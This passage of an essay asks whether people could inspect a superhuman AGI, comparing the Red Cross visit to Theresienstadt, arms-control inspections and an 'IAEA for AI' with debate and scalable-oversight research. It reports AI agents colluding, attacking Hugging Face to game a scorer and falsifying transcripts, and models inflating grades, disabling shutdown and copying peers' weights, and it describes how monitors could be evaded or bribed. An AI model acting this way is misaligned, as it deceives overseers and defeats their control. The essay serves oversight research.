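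If no outside force survived, the right to inspect would depend on the AGI's wish to honour it. That wish would have to persist as the AGI changed itself or built successors. It would also have to cover the purpose of inspection as well as the wording of the agreement, since a captor could keep a promise to allow visits while permitting only 20 interviews a year. An AGI that met both conditions might admit inspectors for centuries. But people would by then be relying on its character for access, and they would have had to judge that character correctly while they could still refuse.

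## Whether inspectors can see what a more capable party is doing

The sceptic's second premise requires an inspector, once admitted, to see through whatever the captor has arranged for the visit. The Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt in June 1944 shows how much a captor can arrange.

### One day in Theresienstadt

Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech) was a fortress town in occupied Bohemia that the Nazis used as a ghetto for deported Jews. Roland Marti, the ICRC's head delegate in Germany, began reporting on it in August 1942. The next month he asked to go there and make sure parcels reached the right people, but the Germans refused. *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026), an article on the ICRC's own blog, uses the organisation's archives to trace the 22 months of negotiation that followed. The Nazis postponed the visit five times between the autumn of 1943 and the following summer.

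They used the delay to prepare. holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* describes how the SS made prisoners mend the roads and plant rose bushes in a central square that had been closed to Jews. The ghetto gained shops, cafés, a bandstand, a playground and a school that never held classes. Most of the indoor improvements were to ground-floor rooms along the visitors' route. In May 1944 the SS deported 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. Officials checked the route several times in advance, ordered prisoners to wear their best clothes, and kept disabled people and war veterans off the streets.

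The ICRC sent Maurice Rossel, a doctor who had started working for it in February. Two Danish officials went with him because Denmark wanted to know about 466 Danish Jews in the ghetto. The tour lasted about eight hours, including lunch, and Nazi officials stayed with the visitors throughout. Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish administration, gave them falsified figures on deaths and food rations. In one hall, children were performing an opera, timed so that the visitors would seem to come across it by chance. The visitors could speak to the Danish prisoners but to almost nobody else. Rossel took 38 photographs, in which the adults appear only at a distance.

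Rossel reported that conditions were acceptable and that the SS let the Jews run their own administration as they saw fit. He also called Theresienstadt a "final camp", from which the authorities did not normally send anyone elsewhere. In fact, the authorities had deported 7,500 people the month before, and that autumn they deported more than 18,000 others to Auschwitz. Having three inspectors helped little, because they all followed the same rehearsed route. The two Danes wrote more guarded reports than Rossel but also missed the deception.

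The conditions the ICRC now insists on would have made the deception much harder. A list of names from an earlier visit would have exposed the deportations, and a private interview might have too. But the 1929 Convention covered prisoners of war and gave Rossel no right to demand either for civilians.

Palmieri doubts that the Nazis fooled Rossel. Rossel knew from other camps how scarce food had become, and he noted that the ghetto had supplies people couldn't find even in Prague. He repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report, which Palmieri reads as a coded warning. This is a generous reading, and when the film-maker Claude Lanzmann challenged Rossel in 1979, Rossel refused to retract what he had written. Even if Palmieri is right, anyone reading the report in 1944 would have had to detect irony in a description of acceptable conditions. Few people had the chance to read it, because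 by September the ICRC had decided not to publicise its delegate's impressions, partly because Germany might use them for propaganda, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*.

The SS had months to prepare for Rossel's visit, chose his route, and decided whom he could meet. With that much control, a captor can deceive an inspector without being cleverer than he is. Rossel would have gained more from being free to choose which doors to open than from being cleverer himself.

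### Who picks the huts

Suppose a camp has 100 huts and the captor mistreats the prisoners in five of them. Delegates have time to enter ten, and they recognise mistreatment whenever they walk in on it. If they pick the ten at random, the chance that they miss all five bad huts is

95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

so they catch at least one about 42% of the time. If the captor can predict which ten they will enter, it moves the mistreatment elsewhere and they catch none.

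The delegates would have to enter 45 huts at random to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If they instead made five visits and entered ten random huts each time, they would have a 93% chance, provided that five huts were bad on every visit.

How the huts are chosen also determines how much a clean report should change an outsider's estimate. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the camp has five bad huts or none. If ten huts picked at random are found clean, she should lower her estimate of the chance of bad huts from 50% to about 37%. If the captor knew in advance which ten would be inspected, they would have been clean whether or not the camp had bad huts, so she should stay at 50%.

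If delegates choose huts by rolling dice, a captor can't predict their choice, however clever it is. But a more capable captor might be able to clean up all 100 huts overnight, whereas the SS needed about half a year to prepare one route. It might also mistreat people in ways that visitors don't notice. If the delegates recognise mistreatment in only one in five of the bad huts they enter, their chance of detecting any falls from 42% to about 10%.

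### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself, using software tools. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a practice program through one particular weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

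These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The terms let OpenAI set the scope and redact non-public material. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked in order to fool it. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly.

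Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. On the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

To check what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their set. They estimated that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90%. Rossel had no comparable way to estimate how much of Theresienstadt he had missed.

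However, agents had altered some of the records. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified entries. The alterations investigators noticed were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify records on a large scale without leaving traces, some intermediate attempts should have turned up. This argument is reasonable for the agents of July 2026, but it would be much weaker for an AGI that could falsify records undetected on its first attempt.

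Three investigators could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators describe these agents as "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's malicious change to someone's private files without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators had a further agent review the episode, that agent suggested that the description might have been too harsh.

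The analysis agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Red Cross delegates would normally avoid a similar arrangement, such as hiring an interpreter from the guards' unit. GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model made up nearly all the rest. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make it more likely to collude.

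Even so, the investigators worked out in six days how many agents took part, how they organised themselves and what they were after, which they could not have done that quickly without AI help. But they had several advantages that inspectors of a superhuman AGI might lack. The company cooperated, and the investigators could read the agents' reasoning. In the cases the investigators saw, agents who wanted to falsify their records were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than any human reader.

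The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, though OpenAI had never set up such a check. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the answers their tasks required and could have handed them in. Their belief in the check deterred them from doing so, but many responded by looking for ways to hide what they had done. A captor who expects an inspection may likewise focus on concealment instead of treating its prisoners better.

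### Copying the commandant

As long as developers control the hardware, inspectors can put a thousand copies of an AI in the same situation and see what each one does. They can then change one detail, such as whether anyone appears to be watching, and run them all again. They can also question copies separately and compare the answers, much as delegates do with prisoners.

Repeated trials can reveal rare misconduct. If an AI misbehaves in 1% of the situations it meets, 300 independent runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. This assumes that the AI treats trial runs like real ones. But AI agents can recognise tests and adapt to them, as METR found when it read the July agents' reasoning about how the scorer would judge them. If an AI recognised 99% of the trial runs and behaved perfectly in those, it would misbehave in only one run in 10,000, and 300 runs would have about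 a 3% chance of catching it.

One remedy is to inspect what the AI has already done in real use. The AI can't change how it behaved before the inspectors arrived, although the July incident shows that it may try to alter the record. Inspectors could also replay real situations to a copy of the AI so exactly that the copy can't tell they are replays.

Comparing the accounts of identical AI copies may not expose a lie, because copies that reason in the same way may invent the same story independently. Prisoners who have never met would struggle to do this. Copies may also be hard to isolate. OpenAI's agents found each other even though the company had tried to keep them apart.

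Developers can also record every number an AI computes as it produces an answer. An inspector might look for patterns that appear when the AI says something it has reason to think false, or check whether its internal activity changes when it believes it is alone. Inspectors have no comparable record of a commandant's thoughts. But having all the numbers doesn't mean understanding them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the speed and complexity of modern AI computations make exhaustive inspection impossible. The inspector again has to choose where to look, this time among billions of numbers.

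All these powers also depend on whoever holds the AI. The METR and Redwood investigators could not question the main model behind the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

A person can sometimes check the work of something far more intelligent, just as a colour-blind inspector can check a claim about colour. Suppose he holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin in secret to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. She must then say whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she will be right every time, but if they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

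Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The prover may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, while the verifier is honest but has limited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing him of a false one (soundness).

With this method, a verifier who can only do quick calculations can check any answer in a class of problems called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if solving them takes an astronomically long time. The method works no matter how much more computing power the prover has than the verifier.

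The guarantee assumes that the prover cannot predict the verifier's coin tosses. In the test with the balls, the verifier must also keep the tosses secret, because a prover who could see behind the verifier's back would pass even if both balls were red. Other interactive proofs, including the standard one for PSPACE, work even if the verifier shows the prover each toss as he makes it. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier knows exactly what the statement means and holds the real balls. A statement like "the captor treats its prisoners decently" lacks the exact meaning of "this number is prime", and nobody inside a closed room can calculate whether it is true.

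### Setting two AIs against each other

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed extending this idea to questions asked in ordinary language. Two AIs take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each AI is trying to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's lies. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper says has to be tested for each kind of question.

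They illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,500. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking only whether that number is prime.

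In a camp, an AI with information about the mistreatment could direct the delegates to a hut where it happened, so they would not need to search 45 huts. This makes debate very attractive for inspection, as long as at least one well-informed AI is trying to expose the captor.

Irving and colleagues show that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly, even when the judge can do only quick calculations. They call this an analogy, since real AIs will not play perfectly and human judges make mistakes. In a first experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels.

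The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues state explicitly that debate works only under that condition. Two AIs can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. At Theresienstadt, the SS controlled the figures, the rooms and the witnesses. A second expert accompanying Rossel could have told him to look upstairs, but the SS could have kept him from going up.

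A dishonest debater may also win by making an argument too complicated to refute. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains an actual factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which, so he can't win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

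Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks his estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns points according to how wrong it was. In the example with ten ranges, Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a claim that is true, and Bob will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by at most one percentage point, so she gains very little from confusing him.

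An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover. However, the computing power needed rises steeply with the number of smaller claims at each step, *q*. It includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, and this factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Debaters would therefore have to break an argument into only a few pieces at a time.

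An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it is stable with *ρ* = 4. A 5% chance of error in each study then means at most a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. A well-behaved AGI might therefore be unable to show that it was well behaved.

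Such guarantees are hard to prove correctly. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects this error. The theorem assumes that training produces debaters who play close to their best, and that human judgement is reliable on the small questions at the end of a debate.

Experiments with human judges give debate some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The participants then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. The accuracy of a weighted vote among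 several people rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate.

Random guessing would have scored 50%, so 57.6% is far from reliable inspection. The participants started at a disadvantage, however, because the design ensured that about half of them held a mistaken view of the topic. AI judges weaker than the debaters got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

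*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why the results vary so much. In its tests on code and logic problems, an AI critic helped a weaker AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. Three of the five pairings met both conditions and gained from debate. In the other two, the judges checked far less often once a critic joined. An inspector with a capable adviser may also be tempted to stop checking. The METR and Redwood investigators had little choice but to trust much of their thousand pages of AI analysis.

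### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Debate is one form of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly such oversight breaks down as the system gets stronger in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

Researchers had AI models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. The models played both roles, and the researchers used the results to rate each model separately as Guard and as Houdini. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models.

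A weak Guard can try to oversee a much stronger Houdini through intermediate models. It oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated how often every step would succeed when the final model was 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

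| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player in the group who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks by far the best, but a judge would get 50% by tossing a coin, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimated success rates generally fall as the capability gap widens, and the gap between people and a superhuman AGI would presumably be much larger than 400 points.

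Engels and colleagues calculated the results for these ladders from curves fitted to single contests, assuming that the steps are independent and that the trends continue. Nobody ran the ladders themselves. The models were those available by early 2025, they deceived only because the researchers told them to, and the escape took place in a role-play narrated by another AI. So I would not put much weight on the exact figures, and we cannot tell from these results how an AGI with its own reasons for hiding something would behave.

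In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the Backdoor Code game, the attacker gained more from extra ability than the Guard did, mostly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. The Guard was no worse at spotting working backdoors from stronger models. People who design inspections may therefore be able to choose tasks in which ability helps the inspector more than the party being inspected.

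Engels and colleagues also consider a case in which people must repeat the whole process and a single failure means they lose control permanently. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of surviving ten attempts is about 35%. Camp inspectors, by contrast, benefit from repetition, because delegates who miss a bad hut in March may find it in June. Inspectors of an AI benefit too, but only while they can still correct what they missed.

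### Whether advanced AI is unmonitorable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot monitor advanced AI accurately enough to foresee some of its capabilities. His reasons are that the systems are complex, human understanding is limited and new abilities emerge unexpectedly. If he is right, an inspector might certify an AI as harmless shortly before it becomes dangerous.

Interactive proofs show that a weaker party can sometimes check a stronger one. This is compatible with Yampolskiy's claim, because a proof or a debate settles only a question that somebody has asked. The question "What will this system be able to do next year that nobody has thought of?" contains no statement for a prover to defend or a critic to attack, and the AI itself may not know the answer.

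A Red Cross delegate can inspect a prison camp without predicting everything the commandant might do. He finds out whether the prisoners are eating, whether anyone has beaten them and whether anyone is missing. Inspectors of an AGI could ask similarly modest questions, and they could answer some of them without understanding the AGI at all. People living under its power would know if they were hungry, just as the prisoners of Theresienstadt did.

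However, modest questions may not be enough at the contested stage. To warn people that an AI would soon be able to take control, an inspector would have to foresee the kind of capability that Yampolskiy thinks people may miss. An inspector who could only document what had already happened would warn them too late.

By the third stage, the AGI's abilities would be obvious, but it would control the evidence. It could run the cameras, keep the records and carry every message between inspectors. It could fake any pixels used as evidence in a debate, and it might be able to predict or rig any coin a verifier tossed. People could still testify to what happened to them personally, but they would find it much harder to learn what was happening in the next town, or to notice that the AGI had gradually persuaded them to accept it.

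## Who could be neutral between people and an AGI

An inspector who could detect what an AGI was hiding would still need to gain access and be believed. Neutrality helps with both in wartime, but the sceptic claims that no human could be neutral towards an AGI.

A perfectly neutral observer would pass four tests:

- it has no stake in who wins;
- it is independent, so neither side gives it orders or decides what it reports;
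- both sides accept it;
- it has a safe base outside the captor's reach, where it can keep its records and publish its findings.

Under international law, a state that privately hopes one side will win can still qualify as a Protecting Power, because the ICRC's definition requires only that it stay out of the conflict and be acceptable to both sides.

### How neutral the neutrals were

Switzerland nearly passed all four tests in the Second World War. It held 219 mandates, according to Swissinfo, and used its position between opposing sides to prevent several crises over the treatment of prisoners.

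However, the Swiss did have a stake. Swissinfo calls their neutrality in those years a "strategic survival asset", and the Swiss government's *Good offices* (2026) still lists Switzerland's own interests among the conditions for offering its services. Their base wasn't entirely safe either, since Axis territory surrounded the country for much of the war. Switzerland's usefulness to both sides helped protect it.

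The United States looked after British and French interests in Germany from 1939 until it entered the war in December 1941, when it handed most of this work to Switzerland, according to the U.S. State Department's *Protection by the United States of interests of belligerent powers*. It was not impartial before then, since it was already sending Britain arms. Yet Germany gave satisfactory replies to most of the British protests that American diplomats lodged in Berlin, and Wylie and Crossland note that the Swiss lacked Washington's political influence. Prisoners may do better with a biased observer that the captor doesn't want to offend than with an impartial one it can ignore.

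Protecting prisoners was much harder for a neutral state that both sides did not accept. The Soviet Union tried to enlist Sweden to protect its prisoners after July 1941, but the attempt failed, with disastrous effects on death rates among prisoners on both sides of the eastern front. Britain regarded Switzerland as neutral, but Moscow refused to, because of Switzerland's real and supposed collaboration with the Nazis. In 1945 the Swiss needed British help to get their Berlin embassy staff out of Soviet custody.

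A captor may also put forward a supposed neutral that is on its side. When the Soviet Union signed the 1949 Conventions, it reserved the right to reject any substitute Protecting Power that the prisoners' own government had not approved. American officials feared that in a future war the Soviet Union would propose a satellite state that it had deliberately kept out of the fighting. An AGI could similarly propose another AI that it had secretly built or won over.

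The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions under which each side is asked to list at least five states it would accept as a neutral. If an AGI and the people in its power drew up such lists, the lists might have no names in common.

### When every human is on one side

If an AGI held all of humanity in its power, every human would fail at least two of the tests, because they would all have a stake in the outcome and no base outside the AGI's reach.

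But an AGI might control one country, or one group of people, before it controlled everybody. People elsewhere could then act as neutral observers, like Switzerland, at least until they thought they were next. They would badly want to know how the AGI treated its captives, because it might later treat them the same way.

Human inspectors could also be useful without being neutral, because the people who might act on their findings would be humans too and fairly ready to believe them. Bias would hurt the inspectors' access to the AI more than their credibility. An AI that people could still shut down would have good reason to keep out an inspector who wanted it shut down, since a single false report might be enough. It might welcome a fair inspector, whose report could clear it of a false accusation. At the contested stage, then, both sides could want an inspector whom neither controlled.

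### Rivals who inspect each other

Arms control shows that inspection can work without a neutral party. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans stayed in Votkinsk for thirteen years. Each side had a reason to tolerate inspectors who worked for its main enemy, because its own inspectors needed the same treatment.

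*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines how common this is in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time.

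They attribute the difference to the number of countries involved, and conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate. Two countries can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat solves this problem, and governments find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political.

The figures are preliminary because they come from a two-day research sprint. They also record what governments chose, which may not be what caught the most cheating. Institutional inspectors account for 47.4% of the multilateral cases, so states still inspected each other in slightly more than half.

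States and companies that compete to build AI could inspect each other in the same way. A rival knows what faults to look for and wants to find them. But it may also steal secrets, or exaggerate a fault to slow a competitor down. The threat of retaliation limits this if each side has about as much to lose.

An agreement between people and an AGI would be bilateral too, so under the usual practice each side would send its own inspectors. People would check what the AGI was doing, and the AGI might check that people were not preparing to delete it, or that they were keeping a promise to pay it. This could work during the contested stage, when each side can still hurt the other. Once the AGI holds the power, it can expel the human inspectors without losing anything.

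### An IAEA for AI

For rivalry among humans, the usual proposal is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is among those who have suggested it, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*

Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, thinks such an agency would have to know where the largest data centres are, check that nobody was secretly moving chips or AI models out of them, and audit the AI systems there against agreed safety standards. Almost everyone would also have to trust it to care only about the facts, so he wants a highly international staff and strict professional norms. He thinks computer chips may be easier to track than nuclear material, because one company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of advanced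 chips and another, ASML, makes the machines it needs.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors propose creating a new organisation instead of giving the IAEA extra work. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. They want inspections to start without any state having to make an accusation because states have historically not demanded inspections of violators with powerful allies. Wasil describes how an ally can also protect a violator after an inspection. In 2021 the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking it, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the UN Security Council.

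Recruiting independent staff would be difficult. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspected companies would therefore want to hire the agency's best inspectors.

Some of the work could begin before any agency exists. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether 24 of the IAEA's tools could be adapted. It rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anybody's consent. It rates compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware as low in feasibility, since they need a central body with the power to demand them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors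 who enter data centres can often take the place of technical verification methods that do not exist yet.

Even a trusted agency may not decide what happens after it reports its findings. In the early 2000s, after whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA inspected the programme and reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 because its government had changed its mind about the terms.

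In 2025, during the bombing of Iran, Brundage pointed out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, and yet "bombs are still falling". The governments involved largely agreed on what Iran had, but Iran seemed to think it might be safer with nuclear weapons, and Israel thought the opposite. An inspector can settle a dispute about facts, but this dispute was mostly about whose security should come first.

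The inspections had also not settled whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about it. Brundage expects a similar "last mile" problem with AI, since it is easier to count huge data centres than to discover that a company has quietly switched off a safety feature. The problem would be severe with an AGI, because an agency could find out how much computing power the AGI had and still not know what it intended to do.

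Time would matter too. The 2016 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that others could respond if Iran broke the terms. Brundage thinks a dangerous change in an AI could plausibly take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows.

The agency would be neutral between states, which have a common interest in not losing control of AI, but not between people and an AGI, because its staff would be captives like everyone else if its warning failed. It would be useful because it could give rival governments a warning they would all believe while they could still act on it.

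### Other AI systems as observers

Human inspectors from any organisation would still be far less capable than the AGI. Brundage hopes that as AI becomes more dangerous, it will also provide highly intelligent and credible "AI auditors". An AI about as capable as the AGI might follow the AGI's reasoning and notice a forged record that no person would catch.

An AI might also have less of a stake than Switzerland did. Developers could try to train one that cared about reporting accurately and was indifferent to its own survival and to which side won. It would still need to care what happened to people, just as ICRC delegates take no side in a war but care a great deal whether prisoners eat. Otherwise, it might accurately record people's mistreatment and see no reason to tell anyone.

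An AI observer could easily fail the other tests. Whoever trained it could have shaped its judgements, and whoever ran its computers could alter it or switch it off. METR's investigators accepted some of this risk when they used OpenAI's model to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents. For a safe base, the observer would need computers and electricity that neither side could seize. For both sides to accept it, people would have to believe that the observer was not working for the AGI, and the AGI would have to believe that the observer was not a weapon.

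Someone would also have to inspect the observer. Developers could plant known faults in other AIs and see whether the observer reported them. But an observer capable enough to detect a superhuman AGI's deception could probably recognize the test as well.

### Many observers and one blind spot

Using several different AIs should make it harder for all of them to fail together. Suppose five AI inspectors each miss 30% of an AGI's deceptions. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about one deception in 400 (0.3⁵).

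Now suppose that one deception in ten exploits a weakness that all five share. To keep each inspector's total at 30%, let it miss about 22% of the other deceptions, independently of its colleagues. The chance that all five miss a deception is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22⁵ ≈ 0.10

or about one in ten. A hundred more inspectors with the same weakness would hardly change this, while one inspector without it might help a lot. An AGI that knew the shared weakness would use it every time, and the five would then be no better than one.

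AIs from different companies may share weaknesses, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. They can also share bad habits of judgement. In *BadScientist* (2025), researchers had an AI agent write scientific papers with no real experiments behind them and submitted them to a panel of AI reviewers. The reviewers flagged problems with the papers' integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The panel needed a rule that a serious doubt about honesty overrides a good score. Adding reviewers wouldn't fix this, because the panel had already noticed the problems.

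To get independent errors, people would have to choose observers that differed in their training data, methods and the information they received. They could also keep a few old, simple systems, which would miss more but be less likely to share a complex weakness with the AGI.

### Whether AIs would protect each other

Observers that could see a fault might still choose to hide it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight AI models for this. Each model got an office task that threatened another model. In some tasks it graded the other model's work, and an honest grade would lead to that model's shutdown. In others it cleared files from a server, and the files included the other model's weights. The tested model also learned how well the two had worked together in the past, but nobody asked it to protect the other model.

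All eight models sometimes protected another model by inflating grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism, copying the other model to a different server, or behaving honestly only when they expected someone to be monitoring them. They did this more often for cooperative models but also for uncooperative ones, with rates as high as 99%. Fortune (2026) quotes two explanations from the researchers, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and "something resembling AI solidarity".

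An AI inspector with a general aversion to causing harm would be lenient with anyone it inspected, but one that felt solidarity with other AIs would side with the AGI against people.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study with five of the models, and most of the trends held, though the rates for one model differed by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose his job if he got a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This result favours the first explanation, at least for these models.

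Both studies used another AI, GPT-4.1 mini, to score many of the results, so they depended on one AI to judge whether others had been too kind. The replication's team checked 50 of GPT-4.1 mini's scores by hand. The experiments also gave the models little reason to be strict, because a false grade saved a colleague and did no obvious harm to anyone else. An inspector who covered for an AGI would be abandoning the people it mistreated, so a model that dislikes causing harm might report the AGI.

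People could reduce this leniency by not telling the AI inspector whose work it was judging or what would follow from a bad report, much as universities remove names from exam papers. This would be harder with an AI clever enough to guess what had been withheld. In one model family, Qwen3.5, larger models generally showed less of the behaviour, but the trend was uneven and is weak evidence about a superhuman AGI.

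AIs could also cooperate against people without feeling sympathy for each other, as OpenAI's agents did in July when cooperating helped with their tasks. An AGI planning to take control might offer each observer a share of what it gained in return for keeping quiet. The commitment problem would then work in people's favour, because the AGI could break its promise after the takeover. If people offered a reward for reporting the plan, an observer that trusted people more than it trusted the AGI would report it.

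To keep a plan secret, the AGI would have to bribe every observer. If ten observers decide independently and each has only a 20% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the ten are copies of one model that always decide alike, that chance is 80%. This is a strong reason to use AIs with different goals and owners as observers, and to keep them from communicating with each other or with the AGI.

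The argument weakens if AIs can make promises that people can't. Two AIs might be able to read each other's code and confirm that neither planned to cheat, or hand control to a successor they had designed together to carry out the bargain. Neither people nor governments can do this. AIs with these abilities would find it much easier to agree with each other than with humans, even if they didn't dislike humans. Large powers seldom consult the inhabitants when they divide territory between them. Similarly, an AI that had faithfully monitored the AGI for years might agree to stop in exchange for a share of the world.

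## Whose reaction would a superhuman AGI have to fear

An inspector's honest report protects people only if someone acts on it. The loss that a captor expects after exposure (L in the restraint condition) therefore has to come from people other than the inspector.

Human captors have feared the enemy, who held some of the captors' own soldiers; neutral states, which could turn against them; the public, which could object; and the victors, who could punish them after the war.

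### Prisoners on both sides

A captor who starves his prisoners has to expect that the enemy will find out and starve captured soldiers from the captor's side in return. A Protecting Power makes this threat more credible because it reports to the prisoners' home government. It can also prevent retaliation for abuses that never happened.

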